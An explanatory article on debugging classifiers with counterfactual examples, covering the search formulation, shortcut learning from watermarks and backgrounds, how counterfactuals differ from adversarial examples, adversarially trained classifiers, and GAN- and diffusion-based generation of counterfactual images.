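# Debugging classifiers with counterfactual examples

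## What a counterfactual example is and what it can show about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse" or photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". A counterfactual example is a copy of an input, altered slightly so that the classifier assigns it a different, chosen class. Comparing the two shows a difference that was enough to change the classifier's decision. If the classifier should ignore that difference, it has a fault, often one that ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal.

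The literature usually starts with the example of a refused loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have approved it at £45,000. This explains only how the decision depends on the facts that went into it, so the applicant doesn't need to know how the bank's model works, though it may hold millions of numbers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had European data protection law in mind and wanted to know what people could usefully learn about automated decisions that affect them. Debugging uses the same kind of example to inform the person who built the classifier or has to approve it.

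*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two portraits that a smile classifier labelled "not smiling", each next to an altered copy that it labelled "smiling". In one copy, the mouth has changed and the person now smiles. In the other, the mouth is unchanged, but a watermark in the corner of the picture is more opaque. The person in that copy still isn't smiling, so the new label suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

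### The search as an optimisation

Most classifiers compute a number first and a class second. Call the number the score and write it f(x) for an input x. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and the inputs at which the classifier switches, where the score is zero, make up the decision boundary. The original is the unaltered input x. The target class is the class that the altered copy, x′, has to receive. For an original with a positive score, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search like this:

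minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here d is a distance between the two inputs and M is the data manifold, the small part of all possible inputs that looks like real data. Without the distance, any input from the other class would qualify, however different it was. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that an arbitrary picture of a dog does not explain why a classifier called another picture a cat, because nearly everything about the two pictures differs. Without the manifold, the search tends to end in changes too faint to see.

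Wachter and colleagues used a version without M. They minimised

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score they wanted, and raised λ until the altered input came close enough to that score. The procedure is ordinary training turned around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, while this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they started it from several random points and kept the best. The other end points are useful too, since they can show different ways of reaching the same decision.

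The choice of d matters a great deal, as one of their experiments makes plain. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, using a dataset known to produce models biased against black students. For five students they then asked what would have given each an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance the answers were absurd. Race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black, came back as 0.9 or −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 appeared instead. They got sensible answers from a different distance:

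d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k usually varies, so the same change counts for less in a feature that varies more. Summing absolute rather than squared differences also favours counterfactuals that change only a few features. With this distance, the grade average stayed the same for all five students. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score, while those for the two black students raised the exam score and also changed the student's race to white.

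That is already evidence of a fault, and Wachter and colleagues explain how much it can show. If the nearest counterfactual example changes a person's race, the network's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part. The same network produced all five answers, and somebody who saw only those for the three white students might have wrongly concluded that it ignored race. Wachter and colleagues also doubted that explanations of single decisions were the best way to uncover systematic bias, and expected more from large-scale statistics. That is a fair point for a table, where race is a column and anyone can group the results by it. It applies less to images, where the suspect feature may be something nobody has thought of recording.

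### Explaining a decision and advising a person

Much of the research that followed kept the example of the loan applicant and studied recourse, which means telling a person what would have to change for an automated decision about them to be different. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) argue that this treats two questions as one, "why was I refused?" and "what can I do to get the loan?" They call an answer to the first a contrastive explanation, which describes a profile that the model would have accepted. They call an answer to the second a consequential recommendation, which is a set of actions that would give the applicant such a profile.

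Recommendations are harder to produce than contrastive explanations, because actions have side effects and some features do not respond to action. A person can change their bank balance directly, but they can change their credit score only indirectly, for example by paying their debts regularly, and they cannot change their birthplace. A good recommendation therefore requires a causal model of the applicant's world, whereas a contrastive explanation requires only the relation between the classifier's inputs and outputs.

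Debugging needs only the contrastive explanation, because the object of study is the classifier. An auditor can change one input and leave the others alone, whether or not a person could do the same. Some explanations that are worthless as advice are therefore valuable for debugging. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East to whom the United States refuses a visa for a conference. A student with much the same record but a different birthplace might well have received one, and this may be the most important fact in the file for somebody checking the decision system.

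The same applies to age, and the survey describes a test for it. One search finds the smallest change that gets an applicant accepted, and a second does the same without allowing age to decrease. If the second search needs a larger change, the first one made the applicant younger, which indicates that the model relies on age. A tool built to give advice would apply the age restriction from the start and never show the smaller change. A debugging search should therefore drop the requirement that a person be able to make the change, but keep the separate requirement that the result look like a real case.

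A counterfactual example can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but someone who understands the task has to judge whether that reliance is a fault. Age, for instance, is a good input for a model of diabetes risk. Wachter and colleagues note that even a proven influence of race on a decision does not by itself establish illegal discrimination, since there may be a justification.

### A worked example with two features

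Take pictures of a small square on a plain background. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each picture: the brightness of the square (the foreground) and the brightness of the background. The classifier's job is to tell bright squares, at 0.5 and above, from dark ones. Suppose that training has left it with this score, where a positive value means "bright square":

f = foreground + 3 × background − 2

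The original's foreground and background are both 0.9. Its score is 0.9 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.6, so the classifier correctly outputs "bright square".

The decision boundary is a straight line, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle. The weights, 1 and 3, give the direction of that path, so when the foreground falls by t, the background falls by 3t. The score drops by t from the foreground and 9t from the background, a total of 10t, so reducing it from 1.6 to 0 takes t = 0.16. The nearest point on the boundary therefore has a foreground of 0.74 and a background of 0.42, which gives a score of 0.74 + 1.26 − 2 = 0. Moving slightly further in the same direction changes the classifier's output to "dark square".

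The background has changed by 0.48, three times as much as the foreground, which has changed by 0.16. At 0.74 the square is still bright by the rule of the task, so the new answer is wrong, mostly because of the change in the background, which should not count. Changing only the square doesn't flip the decision. Even with the square completely black and the background left at 0.9, the score is still 0.7, and the classifier calls the square bright. None of this shows in the original image, where the answer was correct.

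Suppose we measure distance by absolute differences instead of straight-line distance, as in the law-school experiment, and weight the two features equally. Changing the background by one unit shifts the score three times as much as changing the foreground by one unit, so the smallest change that flips the classification leaves the square alone and lowers the background from 0.9 to just under 0.37.

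### Why images are harder than tables

The example was easy because somebody had already reduced each picture to two named numbers. A real image classifier receives pixels. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and hardly any of them means anything alone. "If the red value of pixel 7,310 had been higher" therefore doesn't explain a decision the way "if your income had been £45,000" does.

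Pixel distance is also misleading, as the same classifier shows. Suppose the picture is 64 by 64 pixels and the square is 16 by 16, so the square covers 256 pixels and the background 3,840. If we measure distance by adding up the squared change of every pixel, dimming the background adds fifteen times as much distance as dimming the square by the same amount. The smallest change that flips the classification then turns the square fully black and lowers the background only from 0.9 to 0.67. The classifier still relies three times as much on the background as on the square, but its counterfactual example makes it look sound because a bright square has turned dark, so anyone who trusted the example would miss the fault.

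People do not judge how much an image has changed by summing squared pixel differences. Bender and colleagues describe a portrait that already lies on the border between smiling and serious. A faint adjustment to scattered pixels would push it across and would score very well by that measure. They would rather make a decisive change to the mouth alone, because a person can see it. In their view, changing few meaningful features should count for more than keeping the total change small.

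Image features also have no names. From the law-school table, a program can print a sentence, such as that one student would have had an average prediction if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were white. From a photograph, it can only produce another photograph, and a person has to compare the two and describe the difference. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) therefore defines a counterfactual by a small set of human concepts that change while all other attributes stay fixed. In a successful example from *Explaining in Style*, enlarging a cat's pupils lowers the probability that the classifier assigns to "cat" by ten per cent. To make such changes, many methods use a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images, instead of editing pixels directly.

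### Shortcuts, and two test beds with a known fault

The background in the worked example is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. A spurious feature that the classifier uses is a shortcut. Inspecting the data can suggest a shortcut, but confirming it requires evidence about the classifier, because a classifier can ignore many of the spurious features in a dataset. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is also called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

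Delzer and Bender attribute shortcuts to neural networks' tendency to rely on whichever useful feature is simplest to fit. They give the examples of classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and wolves by the snow behind them. Such a classifier can pass its tests because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same coincidence. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even very large models with broad training pick up such features, including differences between laboratories' scanners in pathology.

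Researchers seldom know in advance which shortcuts a real classifier uses, so they can't tell whether a method has found them all. They therefore plant a fault and check whether the method finds it. Two test beds built this way recur in the experiments on finding and repairing faults.

The Square images are similar to the worked example. Each is a 64 by 64 pixel picture of a small red square at a random position, with mild noise added. Apart from the noise, four numbers determine the image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's two coordinates. The label depends only on whether the square's brightness is below 0.5. The background's brightness is correlated with the label in the training data, and because the background fills most of the picture, classifiers readily learn to use it.

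For the smiling faces, the researchers start from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including one for smiling. They paste a copyright tag into the lower right corner of every picture and vary its opacity from invisible to solid. In the training data, smiling faces usually have a tag of more than half opacity, and unsmiling faces usually have a fainter one. The tag covers a small, known area, so it is easy to check whether a counterfactual example has changed the tag or the face.

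In one version of each dataset, Delzer and Bender gave 98 per cent of the images in one class one kind of background or tag, and 98 per cent of the images in the other class the opposite kind. They allowed only 800 images for training and 200 for validation. That leaves eight training images and two validation images in each of the two groups that break the pattern, such as smiling faces with a faint tag. A classifier that used only the tag would score 98 per cent on the validation images. On their test images, which contain all four combinations in equal numbers, it would score 50 per cent, no better than chance. Debugging has to find this 48-point gap, which the validation score does not reveal.

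This setting is difficult, but in one respect it is easier than auditing a working system. The researchers know that there is one planted fault and what it is, whereas an auditor knows neither.

### What heatmaps leave out

The better-known way to inspect an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the decision. A heatmap is enough for some shortcuts, and it works well when the fault sits in one place, apart from everything relevant. When Delzer and Bender computed heatmaps for their smile classifier, the copyright tag showed up clearly, in some pictures more strongly than the mouth.

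*Explaining in Style* observes that heatmaps work poorly for properties such as size and colour, which have no particular place in the picture, and that they mark where a change would matter without showing what the change would be. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example with two classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Both heatmaps correctly mark the nose, but they are so alike that nobody could tell from them that the classifiers use different features. Counterfactual examples revealed the difference because they moved the two classifiers' scores in opposite directions.

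A single classifier can also produce similar heatmaps for different classes. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) computed heatmaps of one photograph of a chihuahua for the classes "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball", and the three were hard to tell apart. Because the maps marked the same regions as important for all three classes, they don't help explain why the classifier chose "chihuahua". Such a map also doesn't show how much of the marked region would have to change before the classifier gave a different answer.

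Colour casts expose the same weakness in practice. If every slide from one hospital is slightly pinker than those from another, the pinkness lies over the tissue that a pathologist would examine, so a heatmap that marks the tissue could come from either a sound classifier or a broken one. A counterfactual example that changes the tint but not the cells avoids this ambiguity. Delzer and Bender mention a partial remedy for heatmaps, which is to compute the contributions deeper inside the network and group many images by them. This can separate features that overlap in the picture.

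Heatmaps are weakest at showing how a classifier depends on what is absent from an image. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined a picture of a handwritten digit that a classifier labeled a 3. The classifier gave that label partly because the picture lacked a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. The paper's method drew in the missing line, but the two attribution methods it was compared with did not highlight it. Similarly, if a classifier treats a missing watermark as a sign of a straight face, one has to add the watermark to see that dependence.

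However, counterfactual examples are harder to compute than heatmaps. A heatmap method returns a map for any image, but the search for a counterfactual example, as Bender and colleagues concede, can get stuck on a plateau of the score or in a poor local solution, and sometimes it returns nothing.

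## How a counterfactual differs from an adversarial example

When the search described above runs directly on the pixels of a photograph, it can return a useless result. The classifier assigns the altered copy to the target class, but a person who compares the copy with the original sees no difference. Such a copy is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually imperceptibly, so that the classifier errs although the true class is unchanged. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Whether the two differ only in name matters for debugging, because a change that nobody can see is hard to learn from.

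### An invisible change to 150,528 numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier computes a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, in which every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Even changing a single value from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.001.

Now lower every value that has a positive weight by 0.01, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes pushes the score down, and together they shift it by

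150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

An image that originally scored 1.5 now scores just below zero, which puts it in the other class. Each pixel value has changed by a hundredth of its range, or two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too little for anyone to notice.

The effect on the score depends on the direction of the changes. If every value moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.004. Measuring distance by squared pixel differences also favours many small changes over a few large ones. The squared changes add up to about 15, the same as turning five black pixels white, which could shift the score by 0.015 at most. A search that keeps the squared distance small will therefore spread a faint pattern over the whole picture.

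*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this argument. With more input values, the largest change to any one of them can stay the same while the effect on the score keeps growing, so even a very simple classifier can have adversarial examples if its input is large enough. It is doubtful that this also explains the adversarial examples of deep networks, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones. Deep networks still have adversarial examples, though. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues ran a plain search on an ordinary image network, and the network became highly confident of the target class without any visible feature of that class appearing.

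### One search under two names

Some counterfactual methods and some attacks compute exactly the same thing, as Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. For a linear score, an attack called DeepFool moves the input to

x′ = x − f(x) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the nearest point on the decision boundary. The search of Wachter and colleagues ends at the same point if it uses Euclidean distance, a target score of zero and a suitable trade-off between its two terms. For the bright square of the earlier example, the formula gives the same steps as before, 0.16 for the square and 0.48 for the background. For the photograph, it gives a step of almost exactly 0.01 in every value. A person can read the first change and can't see the second.

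Pawelczyk and colleagues proved limits on how far apart a counterfactual and an adversarial example can be when the classifier is only approximately linear around the original input. The limits are tighter when the input is closer to the decision boundary. They also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through a generator. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every feature.

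Their experiments used only artificial two-dimensional points and three tables: income records for 48,842 people, records of 10,000 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, and 1,000 German credit applications. For each case in the income and COMPAS data, they ranked the features by how much each method had changed them, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between counterfactual methods and attacks of the same family was 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. It was lower across families. For example, it was 0.63 between DeepFool and the generator-based counterfactual method for a neural network on the income data.

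This is good evidence that the algorithms for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples largely coincide. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether organisations that give out such explanations are in effect tricking their own models. But every column in a table has a name, so even the output of an attack reads like an explanation. The experiments don't cover photographs, where a developer needs to know whether anyone can interpret the change at all.

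### Proposals for telling them apart

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples came from unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables, and that they were not "possible worlds" because no real photograph looks like them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both claims. They point out that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify a picture. Such a change is very sparse and visible to a person, but knowing which pixel changed does not explain the error. Real photographs can also be adversarial, since researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and classifiers still made the errors.

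Browne and Swift argue that a counterfactual changes numbers that mean something to people, such as an income, while an adversarial example changes numbers that don't, such as single pixel values. They therefore want counterfactuals stated in terms of concepts inside the network. In their invented example, a network that labelled a picture "building" would have labelled it "car" if a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that many hidden units have no such clear meaning. Researchers found one, for example, that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

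A meaningful change can also deceive a classifier. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This change is an attack even though everyone understands what a pet is. Meaningful changes make an explanation useful, but they don't distinguish it from an attack.

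Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by misclassification. He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class, whether rightly or wrongly. An adversarial example is any sufficiently close input that changes the classifier's prediction and makes it wrong. A classifier that gave the true class for every input that has one would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3.

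The word "nearest" excludes irrelevant changes. If an altered loan application raises the income and also changes the applicant's gender, a reader may conclude that gender mattered even if the higher income alone was enough to change the decision. Freiesleben treats this second difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples as minor, and an example that is close but not the closest can still be informative. With photographs, requiring the nearest input in pixel distance would again produce invisible changes.

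Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to give errors on images and sensible answers on tables. An image classifier is reliable near its training data, which fills a tiny part of the space of possible images. Elsewhere it has to extrapolate. Real images of different classes lie far apart, so an input that is very close to the original but is classified differently probably comes from the region where the classifier is unreliable.

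For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that adversarial examples exist if the learned boundary is closer to the original than the true boundary is. They also exist if the two boundaries run in very different directions, even when the learned one is farther away. The bright square is an example of the second case. The true boundary, a foreground of 0.5, was 0.4 away from the original, and the learned boundary was 0.51 away. The search crossed the learned boundary while the square was still bright, so the result is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, although anyone can see that the background has darkened.

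The drawback of his definition is that somebody has to supply the true class. Freiesleben suggested that causal knowledge could replace the true class, so that a change would be adversarial if it altered a causally irrelevant feature. He also expected the two fields to merge. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since used an adversarial method to make counterfactual images, with causal guidance to keep it from altering spurious features.

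### Staying close to real data

Another proposal is to require that a counterfactual example lie on the data manifold. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the strictest version, which searches only the training set and returns the nearest real example that the classifier puts in another class. This excludes invisible noise, but two real photographs usually differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain a decision.

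A looser requirement is a less reliable way to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because researchers disagree about where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. Freiesleben reviews theories that place them in improbable pockets of the manifold or slightly outside it. He thinks the dangerous ones are often realistic images of a kind the classifier has not seen. Some attacks are also designed to stay on the manifold.

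*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that uses the training data. It calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly puts in the same class, without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no correctly classified training example of that class. A doctor given an explanation from such a region would be relying on something unrelated to any known case.

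Laugel and colleagues looked for these pockets by sampling many points around an original, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They then checked which of the points the classifier assigned to that class could be linked to training data by a chain of small steps. Across four small datasets, between 29 and 81 per cent of the originals had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. When they ran three existing search methods on high-risk originals, between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified, depending on the method and dataset.

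All of this data was low-dimensional, and the test does not work well for the problem of invisible changes. It detects isolated pockets, and an adversarial example need not lie in one. With a linear classifier, the straight line between any two inputs on the same side of the boundary never crosses it. Every adversarial copy of the photograph in the worked example is therefore justified, provided that the classifier gets at least one training image of the target class right. Laugel and colleagues themselves report early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to pass the test.

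### A fainter tag and half a smile

The copyright tag in the smiling-faces test bed shows how much these proposals differ. If fading a solid tag on a smiling face made the classifier output "not smiling", the altered image would be an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, because the person is still smiling. But the change would be a good explanation by Browne and Swift's account, because it is easy to see and describe. The altered image would also look like real data, since the training set contains a few smiling faces with faint tags.

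The altered picture would probably pass the test of Laugel and colleagues too. If we gradually straighten the mouth and leave the tag faint, a classifier that uses only the tag will output "not smiling" at every step until we reach a real unsmiling face with a faint tag, which it classifies correctly. The test looks for a connection to the training data, so it can't expose a shortcut that comes from that data.

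A face halfway between smiling and serious causes a different difficulty. If people disagree about its true class, neither answer is a misclassification, so the picture can't be an adversarial example on Freiesleben's definition. But the boundary of a good smile classifier runs through the half-smiles, so the search should end at one of them. Although such a picture shows that the mouth matters, it looks unconvincing. A developer can let the search continue until the classifier is confident and see whether a clear smile appears.

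When the original image is borderline, like the half-smiling portrait that Bender and colleagues describe, an invisible change can flip even a good classifier's prediction. Such a flip is therefore evidence of a weakness only if the original clearly belongs to one class.

For debugging, two separate questions are more useful than a single dividing line: can a person see the change, and has the true class changed? If a visible smile has appeared, the classifier has responded to the right feature in this instance. If only the tag has visibly changed, the picture is both a counterfactual example and an adversarial example, and it suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. If nothing visible has changed in a clear-cut picture, the classifier is fragile.

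### Whether an invisible flip is a finding

Researchers disagree about what a developer should do with an invisible flip. Some consider it a real vulnerability that belongs in any report on the classifier. Browne and Swift warn that people may plant adversarial examples in the world on purpose. Freiesleben gives the example of a postal service that pays the sender five euros for each misdirected letter. An attacker could earn money by adding dots around a handwritten 0 until the classifier labels it a 5.

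*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) takes the other view, that the invisible noise that flips a classifier's answer does not show whether the classifier has learned the right features of a class. A developer who looks at the noise learns that the answer can change, but not whether the classifier normally uses the mouth or the tag.

This second view needs a qualification, because *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that a classifier can be trained on adversarial examples alone. This suggests that the invisible patterns contain information that helps distinguish the classes. The original classifier may well be using that information, but nobody can say what it is, so nobody can judge whether it is a valid reason for the label or trace it to something in the training data.

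The two faults also need different treatment. Fragility calls for measuring how small a change can flip a decision, training the classifier to resist such changes, and being cautious wherever somebody could profit from deceiving it. A shortcut calls for work on the data, such as removing the tags or adding pictures that break the pattern, and for a test on the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Neither treatment reliably fixes the other fault. Because a plain search can flip the decision on so many pictures with invisible changes, a flip alone is almost no evidence of which features the classifier uses. An audit should therefore report invisible flips as a result about robustness and leave them out of the evidence for or against a shortcut.

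### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

For one kind of classifier, the plain search does give visible changes. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training first looks for the small change to each image that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, write the goal as

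minimise over the weights: E [ max L(x + δ, y), over δ ∈ Δ ]

where L is the error, y the true class, E the average over the training data and Δ the set of permitted small changes.

In the linear example, an attacker who may move every value by 0.01 can shift the score toward the wrong answer by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, which was about 1.5. Adversarial training applies this worst-case shift to every training image. Thousands of tiny weights that each add a little accuracy then do more harm than good, unless they belong to a pattern strong enough to outweigh the shift. The resulting classifier depends more on features that a small change can't erase. The search has to alter those features to flip the classifier's answer, and people can usually see them.

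Santurkar and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers to turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges, just by following the gradient of the target class's score. Some of their horse-and-zebra classifiers had learned to rely on the background, so the search produced no meaningful change to the animal. They treated this as a failure, but it would show an auditor that the classifier had learned a shortcut. It is still unclear why adversarial training makes these image changes possible. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions two possible explanations, that the network learns more high-level features and that its gradients stay closer to the data manifold.

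Boreiko and colleagues applied the idea to debugging. They limited how much the image could change and searched within that limit for the version with the highest classifier confidence in the target class. The results again depended on how distance was measured. Summing absolute differences gave isolated pixels in unnatural colours, while Euclidean distance altered the background as well as the object. A compromise between the two, which raises each difference to the power 1.5, kept most changes on the object. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for 94 images. With the compromise distance, they saw meaningful features of the target class in 63 per cent of their judgements, but considered the picture realistic in only 38 per cent.

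Even so, the pictures revealed faults that nobody had planted. The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the target class was "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, text-like marks kept appearing. Boreiko and colleagues looked through the 1,300 training images of that class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they altered an image of a coral reef towards the class "white shark", the search produced a grid instead of a shark. Many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage.

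These findings also show that a classifier can resist small changes and still rely on shortcuts, since a watermark is far too visible for adversarial training to stop a network from using it. However, the findings apply to the adversarially trained classifier, and an auditor usually has to assess a different one. The robust network of Boreiko and colleagues classified 57.5 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Few organisations would accept that loss of accuracy for clearer explanations. Training a robust copy for the audit doesn't solve the problem either, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses. The copy may ignore a faint feature that the original relies on, or use a shortcut that the original doesn't.

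Counterfactual examples from a robust classifier can still suggest what to test in an ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues pasted the iStockphoto watermark onto test images and gave them to ordinary networks as well. Without the watermark, 90.3 per cent of the images that the ordinary network with the same design as the robust one labelled "Granny Smith" belonged to that class. With the watermark, the figure fell to 53.2 per cent. The counterfactual examples only suggested this test, and the evidence against the ordinary network comes from its result.

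Augustin and colleagues tried to combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one. When they used an ordinary classifier alone to guide an image generator, the pictures hardly changed. They therefore took the direction that raises a robust classifier's score for the target class fastest and, where necessary, adjusted it to lie within a fixed angle of the same direction for the ordinary classifier. If that angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step still raises the ordinary classifier's score for the target class. This gives visible changes that flip the ordinary classifier's decision, but which features change depends partly on the robust classifier. An auditor who sees a watermark appear in such a picture still has to check which of the two classifiers is responsible.

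## How realistic counterfactual images are made

Searching directly over pixels for a change that flips an ordinary classifier's prediction produces noise that people can't see. To make a visible, realistic change, a method has to draw on something outside the classifier, either other photographs or a generator. All the methods below leave the classifier's weights unchanged. They differ mainly in how much access to the classifier they need and in what they allow to change.

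### Swapping parts of two photographs

The simplest source of realistic material is another photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with the original and a "distractor", a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They then look for the fewest regions of the original they can replace with regions of the distractor to change the classifier's decision.

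The replacement happens inside the network. An image network typically turns a picture into a coarse grid, where each cell is a list of numbers describing one area, and then computes the class from the grid. The bird classifier in these experiments had a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. The search copies one cell of the distractor's grid over one cell of the original's, runs the rest of the network and records the target class's score. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells and keeps the swap with the highest score, then looks for the next swap, until the network outputs the target class. An auditor therefore needs to be able to read and overwrite the network's intermediate values.

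On photographs of 200 bird species, the search needed an average of 5.3 swaps when the distractor came from a similar species and 7.4 when it came from a random one. The search took one to two seconds per image. One published example helps explain why the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird. The photograph hardly showed the red spot on the bird's wing, and when the distractor was a clear picture of a red-winged blackbird, the search copied over the red spot.

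Other swaps make little sense to a person. In one, the distractor's long legs replaced the original bird's head, perhaps because this turned the bird's shape around. The swaps that changed the decision were made in the grid, and Goyal and colleagues pasted the pictures together afterwards as illustrations. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) reduced the mismatches by allowing swaps only between matching parts, such as a head for a head. They also drew on several distractors at once, and their search ran about ten times faster than a competing method. But a swap can only use what some photograph contains, so it cannot make a tag slightly fainter or a smile slightly wider.

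### Training a generator for one classifier

A generator can produce such in-between pictures. For several years the usual choice was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator D receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pursues

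min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real picture. In practice the two networks take turns. The discriminator gets better at spotting generated pictures, and then the generator changes so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes a variant, Triple GAN, that adds a classifier as a third network and trains all three in turn. That would defeat the purpose of debugging, which needs the classifier to stay as it is.

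Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator around a fixed classifier. Their generator receives a picture and a requested score, for example a 40 per cent probability of "smiling", and has to return a version of the picture that gets this score. A series of rising requests gives a strip of pictures in which whatever the classifier responds to becomes gradually more pronounced. The training loss has three terms:

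L = L_realism + λ₁ L_score + λ₂ L_original

The realism term is the GAN contest just described. The score term penalises the gap between the requested score and the score the classifier gives the generated picture. The last term preserves the original by training the generator to return it when the requested score is the original's own, and to turn an altered picture back into the original. Without this term, the generator could produce a convincing picture of somebody else for every request.

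Training the networks requires the classifier's gradients, which describe how its score changes when each input value changes slightly. Once trained, the networks can produce a new counterfactual example in a single pass. But they have to be retrained from scratch for every new classifier. Augustin and colleagues also raise this objection against the GAN in *Explaining in Style*.

The pictures also lose detail. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) list earlier results on the CelebA faces. A face-recognition network still recognised people in 85.3 per cent of cases after Progressive Exaggeration changed whether they smiled, and in 72.2 per cent after it changed their apparent age. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute such losses to methods that compress a picture into a short code, which discards unusual details that no decoder can restore.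 An auditor who compares two such pictures has to ignore many differences that have nothing to do with the classifier.

### Noising and denoising

Diffusion models keep more of the original, and one trained model can serve any number of classifiers for the same kind of picture. A diffusion model combines a fixed recipe for adding noise with a network that learns to remove it. The recipe is

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

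where x is the clean picture, ε is random noise and t is the number of the step. The constant α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When α_t is 0.64, for instance, every pixel keeps 0.8 of its value and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. At the last step practically nothing of the picture remains.

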